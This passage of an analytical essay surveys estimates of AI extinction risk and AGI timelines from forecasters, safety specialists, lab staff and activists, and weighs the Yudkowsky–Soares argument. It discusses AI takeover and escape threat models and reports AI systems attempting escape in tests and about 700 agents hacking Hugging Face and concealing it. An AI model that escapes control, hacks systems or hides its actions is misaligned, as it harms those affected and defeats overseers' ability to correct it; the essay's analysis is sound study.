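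In one of the panel's best-known results, experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, meaning a scenario in which AI can outperform the best human workers. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that rapid progress would not happen could also answer 23%, if they expected that share of panellists to choose "rapid" mistakenly. The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording after readers pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

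### When the panel expects AGI

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050.

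The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming the condition is met. Since the condition has an 80% chance of being met, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 or 2058. That is about ten years later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI includes physical work and should be harder to achieve. Economists and policy specialists make up more than half of this panel, but forecasts hardly differ by profession, so the wording of the questions is a more likely cause of the gap.

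Superforecasters used to expect AGI later than the experts did, but their conditional middle year is now 2047, three years before the experts'. Both groups also answered a question from 2025 again, about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap fell by about half in nine months. Four months of debate in 2022 narrowed the gap much less, though on a different question, so watching AI improve may persuade superforecasters more than arguing with experts does.

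### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less.

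The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. They also noted that mathematics is easy to check, which helps in training AI. The pessimists replied that a Millennium problem can take a whole career, far longer than the afternoon a gifted teenager needs for an olympiad problem. Many thought current AI could apply known techniques but couldn't come up with the new ideas a Millennium problem needs.

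In November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The question may still stay open for years because it depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that Clay waits at least two years after a solution is published, so he gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Clay took seven years over the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before, and a similar wait this time would keep the question open until about 2033.

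Forecasters who gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 may therefore have been reading the prize rules carefully, not doubting AI. The 2040 deadline leaves plenty of time for the prize's formalities, so an answer of 30% or less was mainly a judgment about what AI could do. After the Riemann proof, that answer looks much too low. If the question resolves as yes by 2040, a forecast of 81% will have a Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.49 for a forecast of 30%.

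### Does the panel ask about extinction?

The institute's published findings from the panel's survey of major risks, held in May and June 2026, include no estimate of extinction. The closest outcome they cover is a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The experts' median probability of this by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An unconditional forecast should fall between those figures, below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for a very similar event. The panel's wider mix of professions may explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone has become less worried.

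In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about this, with a median of 70% against 62%. The public's median was 35%. Superforecasters evidently don't believe that AI will be harmless in general. Some panellists argued that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one could happen. Anyone who believes this can consistently think that a smaller disaster is likely and extinction very unlikely.

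The experts also expect great benefits from rapid progress, even though they gave that scenario five times the slow scenario's risk of a global catastrophe. In the next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that US life expectancy would reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

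The tournament's medians remain the institute's main estimates of extinction risk. Participants finalized their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

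## What AI safety specialists and laboratory staff estimate

For at least five years, people who work on AI safety have given higher estimates of extinction risk than the 5% median among AI researchers in general. Their estimates come from small surveys within a field where many people know one another and, since September 2026, from company staff who have publicly volunteered figures.

### An early survey of safety specialists

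In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 of them answered. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and reached the rest through contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*).

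Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been". Only the cause differed:

| Cause of the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

Some respondents said they gave the second cause a higher probability because even if researchers solve the technical problem, the companies building AI might ignore the solution or apply it badly.

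Neither question was about extinction. A future in which everyone is healthy and rich could still be drastically worse than the best one available, and a respondent who believes this could give a high answer without expecting any deaths. One respondent answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between that broad reading and one in which the world is destroyed. Another answered 50% to the second question but said the answer might be more like 15% on a narrower reading. The 30% median therefore isn't directly comparable with the AI researchers' 5%, because the two figures don't measure the same risk.

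The survey is better evidence of how much specialists disagreed. One person answered about 2% to both questions, while another answered 98% and 96%. It also found less concern than Bensinger had expected. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. Of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. If the true share had been 80% and these 19 were typical, a result that low would occur about 2% of the time. Bensinger thinks opinion had partly shifted since 2017, but concedes that the result casts doubt on his prediction.

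### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees before the February 2026 summit and published results for the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
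| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The lowest estimate among the 59 was 5%, the same as the median answer among AI researchers in 2023. Nine people gave 70% or more.

The risk question is closer than Bensinger's to the one AI Impacts asks, but it doesn't mention AI. Attendees should therefore have included any risk they saw from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One wrote that most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war, which they saw as a consequence of technological progress. Most attendees probably had AI mainly in mind, but nobody's estimate for AI alone can exceed their estimate for all causes, so the group's median p(doom) can't be above 25% and may be lower.

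Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another didn't count a future in which humans deliberately hand control to a successor species that keeps many of their values. So the two could give different answers even if they expected the same future.

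The organisers' definition of AGI was similar to AI Impacts' definition of full automation of labour (FAOL), but it required AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy rather than all of them. In 2023, the researchers estimated a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, about 83 years after the attendees' median date for AGI.

Part of that gap must come from the last tenth of jobs, which could take much longer than the rest, and part from more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Neither explains why the attendees agreed so closely. None of them put the 50% date after 2045, whereas 15% of the AI researchers who gave years for HLMI in 2023 put it at least 50 years away. One reader of the results pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is very distant has less reason to go into AI safety. The narrow range may therefore reflect who joins the field as much as what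 its members have learned there.

The attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but only slightly. The correlation between the AGI date and the risk estimate was −0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for:

(−0.25)² ≈ 0.06

Differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, so two attendees who agree on the date will often give very different estimates of the risk. With only 59 people, even the 6% is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a moderate correlation of about −0.48 to none. The 2100 deadline can't explain the link, because everyone's 50% date falls at least 55 years before it. A likelier reason is that early AGI leaves less time to prepare.

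### Who got an invitation

Discussing the results online, one critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a set of ideas common in the effective altruism movement and at the Berkeley and Oxford offices where many of its members work. He guessed that these ideas represent about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that attendees had read memos by prominent proponents of these ideas before answering, so the results partly reflected the organisers' own views but were presented as the opinion of "leaders and key thinkers".

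A second critic named other schools of thought that the summit might have missed, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning. He also doubted that everyone at such a large gathering could be a leader. An attendee replied that about half of the five schools on his list were decently represented.

The organiser who replied agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, but thought the critic had exaggerated the memos' influence. Many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, and would have thought about the questions long before that. After the first few recommendations, attendees' votes decided which memos were prominent.

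The complaint about the memos matters most for another part of the survey, on how the field should divide its resources. In that part, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power, a danger that several popular memos had stressed. Those memos seem less likely to have changed anyone's estimate of extinction or disempowerment by much.

The guest list could have affected the 25% median more, but the direction isn't obvious. More guests from MIRI or PauseAI would probably have raised it, and more academics would probably have lowered it. The criticism does rule out treating 25% as the opinion of safety specialists in general.

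### From takeover to extinction

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, joined the same discussion when a reader asked him for the probability of human extinction within ten years. He answered with the probability of an AI takeover, which he put at about 35% over that period. For what would happen next, he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time. Together these give

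0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

Greenblatt's 9% includes any extinction that the takeover causes within the following 300 years, so the chance that everyone is dead in ten years must be lower.

Greenblatt's 25% combines several guesses, which he sets out in notes for Redwood Research. He starts with AI systems that hold all the power and care nothing for people. They would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth, for instance by boiling the oceans. But sparing humanity would cost them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use, so a very weak preference for keeping people alive might be enough. He puts the chance that they have at least this weak motive at about 85%, and the chance that it proves insufficient at about 20%:

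0.85 × 0.8 = 68%

The motive might be too weak if, for example, rival AI systems were racing each other and none could risk the delay. Greenblatt lowers the risk of extinction from industrial growth to 15% after allowing for stronger motives, AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, and growth that kills many people but not all. He adds about 4% for AI systems that want to kill people and 5% for killing during the takeover, for a total of roughly 25%.

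The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AI systems would care at least a little about human survival. One reader replied that he couldn't put this chance above 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that this weak motive exists and is enough to save humanity falls to 12%. If nothing else could save humanity, the probability of extinction after a takeover would be about 88%, and Shlegeris's estimate of extinction would rise from 9% to 31% with no change in his estimate of the chance of a takeover.

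In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people would fight back rather than passively let an industrial boom kill them.

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and doesn't think the disagreement should change what people do. He argues that a takeover would be bad enough to justify trying hard to prevent it, whether the chance of extinction afterward is 10% or 90%. That is reasonable for people deciding whether to work on safety, but less helpful to a member of the public who has read that AI may kill everyone and wants to know how likely that is.

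### Does learning about AI safety make people more worried?

If safety specialists have better information than other AI researchers, their higher estimates deserve extra weight. Severin Field looked for such a connection in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and found most of his safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the project. He didn't ask for a p(doom). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for six of them:

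| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
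| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differed most over whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people could switch off a misbehaving system, and much less over whether AI would try to preserve itself. But the column for safety researchers covers very few people. Field gives their share as 9.3%, which matches 8 people out of 86 but no whole number of people out of 111. Every average in the column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people.

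Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off, and they think talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Respondents who agreed with one statement from either worldview tended to agree with the others from that worldview.

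These correlations are evidence that the beliefs go together, but not that the experts fall into two camps, because the same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly between the two extremes. At least 20% of respondents must have held parts of both views, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

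Field also asked how well people knew certain AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), similar in strength to the one between timelines and risk at the summit.

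The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the term, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 of the 111 respondents (23%) knew the term, and about four of those 26 agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all eight safety researchers were among the 26 and none of them agreed, the share among the other 18 would be 22%. The gap would then shrink from 26 percentage points to 19, and it would depend on four people's answers.

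Even a solid correlation wouldn't show what causes what. Learning the arguments may make people worried, worried people may look for the arguments, or friends and colleagues may supply both the vocabulary and the concern. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites him as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly" from how much exposure they have had to safety ideas, but his correlations can't support that causal claim.

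His survey did test this directly. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random: a summary of the risks by Stuart Russell, a vivid account of near-future AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about the effect of years in the field, because respondents read for only a few minutes.

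The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had much more exposure to the arguments, but eight weeks of debate hardly changed their estimates. This is fairly strong evidence that hearing the arguments isn't enough to make sceptics agree with safety specialists, though it may have more effect on people who haven't yet made up their minds.

People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about conventional machine learning than the others. A sceptic could therefore argue, with as much justification as Field, that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work.

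### What laboratory staff have said in public

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about systems that could improve themselves.

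Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a minimum, which Maxwell's headline presents as exactly 10%. Hubinger could mean 11% or 50%. The figure is also high for extinction alone. If he agreed with Greenblatt that a takeover leads to extinction a quarter of the time, he would have to put the chance of a takeover above 40%, and higher still if some of those extinctions happened after the decade ended. He may instead think that a takeover would usually kill everyone.

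Three weeks later Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, similarly put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He was speaking in one of a series of video testimonials that the safety nonprofit Palisade Research had collected from current and former laboratory staff. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report from 29 September in the Jerusalem Post, quotes his estimate without a deadline, so it may be less pessimistic than Hubinger's.

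These statements show that some well-informed people inside the leading companies think extinction is a serious possibility, but not how many of their colleagues agree, because the speakers volunteered their views. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes Hubinger's estimate as unprompted, but he was replying to a colleague's resignation, and one of Coxon's posts drew more than 24 million views. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of warnings from nine experts, credits Coxon with prompting others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up. Someone at the same companies who put the risk at 0.5% had much less reason to post, and an organisation collecting warnings has little reason to include them.

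In a hypothetical company of 1,000 researchers, 100 put the risk at 10% or more and 900 put it at 1%. If one in twenty of the worried researchers speaks out and everyone else keeps quiet, the public hears five estimates, all of at least 10%. The public would hear the same five estimates if all 1,000 were worried and one in 200 spoke out, so nobody outside the company could tell the two cases apart.

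Laboratory staff may also feel pressure to understate their estimates in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, some of the most worried may say nothing publicly at all. This is one former employee's impression of his colleagues, but it is a good reason to prefer anonymous surveys to public statements as evidence of what laboratory staff believe.

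The anonymous evidence is limited. Researchers in industry gave a median estimate of 5% for an extinction-level outcome in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which suggests that Hubinger and Nanda are more worried than most of them. But "industry" includes far more than the few companies building the most advanced models, and the answers are three years old. Bensinger's survey more directly targeted safety researchers at those companies, but no respondent named DeepMind as their employer.

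## What activists estimate and why their figures run higher

Some people who campaign against developing more powerful AI put the probability of human extinction above 90%, far higher than the median in any survey of AI researchers or safety specialists. Others in the movement give figures that many researchers would accept. Activists disagree about how strong the case for doom is and how likely governments are to stop the technology in time.

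### Who the activists are

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest funder. PauseAI wants governments to halt work on the most powerful general systems until developers can prove them safe, but it would leave almost all existing AI legal. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, leads a separate organisation called PauseAI US.

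Stop AI grew out of a quarrel over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break the law in their protests, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". The two men founded Stop AI in 2024, and its members later blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI company Conjecture, lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations. Its most notable success, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, was getting British MPs and Lords to sign a statement about extinction risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on technical research before it turned to advocacy. Its president, Nate Soares, now calls for an international ban on research towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at practically every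 mental task.

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of any of these groups' members, so there is no activists' median to compare with the AI researchers' 5%, only a handful of figures from well-known campaigners. These campaigners may be more worried than the typical volunteer, since someone who puts the risk at 90% has more reason to make campaigning a career than someone who puts it at 3%.

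Supporting a campaign doesn't reveal a person's estimate either. *Why They're Worried* (2023) surveyed early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter about why they had signed. Their reasons varied widely, and many signatories were not certain that AI threatened humanity's existence.

### The figures that are public

| Campaigner | Probability | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity | none given |
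| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 84% | very bad outcomes, such as extinction | none given |
| Nate Soares | more than 50% | no humans left | about 2036 |
| Liron Shapira | roughly 50% | AI kills all humans | "within our lifetimes" |
| Joep Meindertsma | 40% | very bad outcomes, such as extinction | none given |

Soares gives the clearest figure. In October 2026 a podcast host asked him whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. He replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He also said he didn't think the outcome was inevitable, so his estimate allows for governments stepping in.

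A year earlier he had given a less direct estimate. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reports his view that a child born now is likelier to die from something AI does than to finish high school. If about 90% of children would otherwise finish, and x is the probability that AI kills the child first, the comparison requires

x > 0.9 × (1 − x)

which holds when x is above about 47%. That amounts to nearly even odds by the early 2040s. His newer statement gives at least even odds several years sooner, though both are minimums, so they don't prove that he changed his mind.

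Yampolskiy's 99.9% comes from the headline of VladTV's June 2026 interview, *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*. It is less than one percentage point above the 99% usually attributed to him, but it lowers the implied chance of human survival from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. That smaller chance has to cover everything that might save us, including things nobody has thought of yet. It is hard to see what evidence about a technology that doesn't exist could support that much confidence.

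The figure for Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is only a lower limit. PauseAI ranks him just above ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of dying within ten pulls is

1 − (5/6)^10 ≈ 84%

Elmore isn't on the list, but Goldman describes a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds up a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". Read literally, the sign means that extinction is certain if anyone builds such AI, but it doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to build it.

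Meindertsma's 40% is much lower than some researchers' estimates. PauseAI ranks Jan Leike, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who has headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, above Meindertsma, its own founder. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, a computer science professor who works on alignment at a major AI laboratory puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the risk of permanent disempowerment by then at 85%. The professor's p(doom) is higher than Meindertsma's only if doom includes permanent disempowerment. People interested in the subject disagree about whether it does, and about 80% of the 21 respondents in *Quick polls on AGI doom* did not count disempowerment.

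Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, would throw out all of these numbers. He wrote *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* in response to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Gold argues that stating a probability implies expertise, though nobody has seen AI cause an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. His warning about false authority applies especially to figures with a decimal point. But refusing to give numbers would also hide how widely Meindertsma and Yampolskiy disagree, even though both are worried about the same thing.

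Some of the figures will also be easier to test than others. If humanity is still here in late 2036, that will favour an estimate of 1% over one of 50% by 99 to 50, or about two to one. This is modest evidence, but far more than survival would provide against Hubinger's 10%. Survival can't count against Yampolskiy's 99.9% in the same way unless he gives it a deadline.

### How soon they expect it

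In September 2025 Soares said that superintelligence might arrive that year or take ten years, but probably wouldn't take 20 (Bateman and Soares (2025), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*). He compares predicting the date to watching primates evolve. Chimpanzee brains are close to human brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation, and an observer who had seen only monkeys could not have known how near that threshold was. His range is much closer to the safety leaders' median of 2033 for AGI than to the AI researchers' 2047 for human-level machines.

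PauseAI makes no such forecast. Its *FAQ* puts superintelligent AI anywhere from months to decades away and recommends acting as though little time remains. One reason it gives is that forecasters had expected an AI to pass the SAT, the American college entrance test, in 2055, and one did so in 2023. The recommendation is a way to handle uncertainty, so someone can follow it and still think the most likely date is decades away.

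Meindertsma applied the same policy in April 2024 when he explained, on the podcast episode Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), why the pause should start at once. Waiting for the year by which researchers give superhuman AI a 50% chance would mean accepting a 50% chance of being too late. He preferred to stop when the chance reached 1%, and he thought the next big training run already carried more than a 1% chance of producing a dangerous system. Small risks of this kind accumulate. At exactly 1% per run, the chance of at least one dangerous system in a hundred runs would be

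1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

He was talking about a system with dangerous capabilities existing at all, which is far less severe than everyone dying, so the 1% can't be compared with his p(doom) of 40%.

### Estimates that already count on a pause

Meindertsma's 40% already allows for the chance of a pause. It becomes 80% for a world without one if a pause accounts for 50 of the other 60 points, but the note on PauseAI's list says only "largely", and the answer also depends on how safe a pause would make us. Let a be the chance of an effective pause, r the risk that remains if it happens, and d the risk if it doesn't. His overall estimate is then

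0.40 = a × r + (1 − a) × d

Solving for d gives

d = (0.40 − a × r) / (1 − a)

| Chance of a pause | Risk without one, if a pause removes all danger | Risk without one, if a pause leaves a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 53% |
| 40% | 67% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 70% |

"Largely" should mean more than half of the 60 points, so the chance of a pause can't be much below 30%. Meindertsma therefore seems to put the risk without a pause at anywhere from just over 50% to 80% or more. His view of what happens if AI companies carry on as they are is closer to Yudkowsky's than his place on the list suggests.

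People who agree about AI can also report different figures because they disagree about politics. Suppose two people think the risk without a pause is 80% and that a pause would remove it. One thinks a pause has an even chance of happening and reports a p(doom) of 40%. The other gives it a 5% chance and reports 76%. This could explain some of the gap between Meindertsma and the people above him on the list. In 2024 he complained that politicians weren't taking a pause seriously, but he thought governments could enforce one if they chose to, because a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

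Soares's estimate can be broken down the same way. If he thinks superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, then a greater than 50% chance of extinction within a decade implies at least a 53% chance that somebody builds it by then (0.50 / 0.95). On those assumptions, most of the chance he gives humanity of surviving the decade comes from the possibility that nobody builds it.

The surveys of researchers don't separate these two opinions. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome, without saying whether to assume a pause, so a respondent who expected strict regulation could answer 5% while believing that unregulated AI would be far more dangerous. Kestin and Soares told their Harvard audience to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", but didn't also ask the question without that assumption.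 Asking the same people both versions would show how much of the researchers' optimism depends on expecting governments to act.

### The case for near-certain doom

The best-known argument for a very high estimate is in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four main premises:

1. Companies will build AI that is smarter than humans.
2. Nobody can reliably set its goals.
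3. Most of the goals it might end up with leave no room for humans.
4. There is no second try, because the first failure with a sufficiently powerful system is final.

The title makes a conditional claim that depends only on the last three. The first matters to anyone turning that claim into a forecast.

**Someone will build it.** Soares points out that the leading companies have said they intend to, that they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and that machines went from being unable to hold a conversation to holding one in about five years. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Meindertsma for Clearer Thinking, presented the sceptics' case that intelligence isn't one quantity. A system can know more than any human and still reason badly, so progress might produce many specialised abilities but never a machine that is better than humans at everything.

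Meindertsma answered that an AI doesn't have to be better at everything, and needs only a dangerous combination of skills, such as hacking and manipulating people. This is a good reply to the claim that there is nothing to worry about, but it supports the book's argument less than it seems to, because humans might be able to defeat an AI with serious weaknesses.

**Nobody can set an AI's goals.** Engineers build a modern AI by writing a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they understand the procedure much better than the result. Soares compares this to breeding animals without understanding their DNA. As evidence he cites laboratory tests in which AI systems appeared to try to escape, though he grants that they may have been playing a role. Better evidence came in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and, in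 many cases, tried to hide the hack. Gioino reports that the incident gave Soares hope because it demonstrated part of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knows, causing lasting harm.

Gowers, a mathematician who recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, argued at the time that an AI could kill us on purpose only if it had wants, and that it was unclear whether an AI could have any. He now considers this a common first objection with well-known answers. The usual answer is that the argument for AI being dangerous doesn't depend on it having feelings. A chess program has no desire to win, but it finds the moves that beat you, and a system that works around every obstacle to reach an outcome is dangerous for the same reason.

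Greg Kestin raised a harder objection with Soares at Harvard. Language models learn from human writing, so they may grasp what people value far better than earlier designs would have. Current models do seem to understand instructions in roughly the way we mean them, which was not obvious in advance. The reply is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist understands his victims. Both sides can point to current systems, which usually behave as intended but sometimes do something alarming. Neither pattern shows what a much more capable system would do.

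**Its goals leave no room for us.** The argument here is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, so an AI would compete with us for resources even if it bore us no malice and its goal had nothing to do with people. Soares says humans don't hate ants, but the ants die when we build a skyscraper over their nest. Bateman adds that most of the damage people do to wildlife comes from taking over habitat. The book describes factories that overheat the planet.

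But humans haven't wiped out ants. We have driven many species extinct without trying to, yet we also spend money to protect some that are of no use to us. Ryan Greenblatt's much lower estimate, about a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, rests mainly on AI having a similarly slight concern for people. Supporters of the book's argument reply that ants survive because humans can't yet use every square metre of the Earth, and that even a slight concern for humans is a goal somebody would have to give the system. If nobody can set its goals reliably, it would have that concern only by luck. I don't think that's out of the question for a system trained on billions of pages of human writing.

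**There is no second try.** Most technologies became safe through accidents that people survived and learned from. Engineers can test methods for aligning AI on weak systems and learn from the failures, but a method must eventually work on a system strong enough to take over if the method fails. Soares thinks humanity could probably solve the problem with three retries, but doesn't expect it to get them.

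Bateman objected that an escaped AI would resemble a criminal cartel or a terrorist group, which governments know how to monitor and attack. Unlike early humans, it would also have to gain power while a suspicious rival watched it. Soares accepts that people might recover from some early escapes, but he thinks that once AI passes a certain level of ability, the contest would be like an army from 1800 facing a modern one. He also doubts that people would respond competently. Ten years earlier, others had assured him that nobody would connect a powerful AI to the internet, but companies did so as soon as they could.

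The disagreement is largely about speed. If AI improves gradually, there may be many incidents like the one at Hugging Face, each a little worse than the last, and people may react before one is fatal. If AI systems start improving themselves and cross the dangerous range in weeks, there may be no useful warnings. Soares's point about competence matters even if progress is gradual, because warnings help only if someone acts on them.

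Each premise is plausible, but each also faces an objection that informed people take seriously, so near-certainty is difficult to defend. For the book's conditional claim to be 95% likely, the last three premises must have an average probability of more than 98%, with each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true. If each is 80% likely, the claim is 51% likely. That would still be an extraordinary risk, but it is much lower than the certainty expressed in the book's title.

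The talk at Harvard gives some idea of how persuasive the case is in person. After about an hour of presentation, debate and questions, the mean estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares found the largest changes among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts are harder to persuade, and some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

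### Does multiplying the steps mislead?

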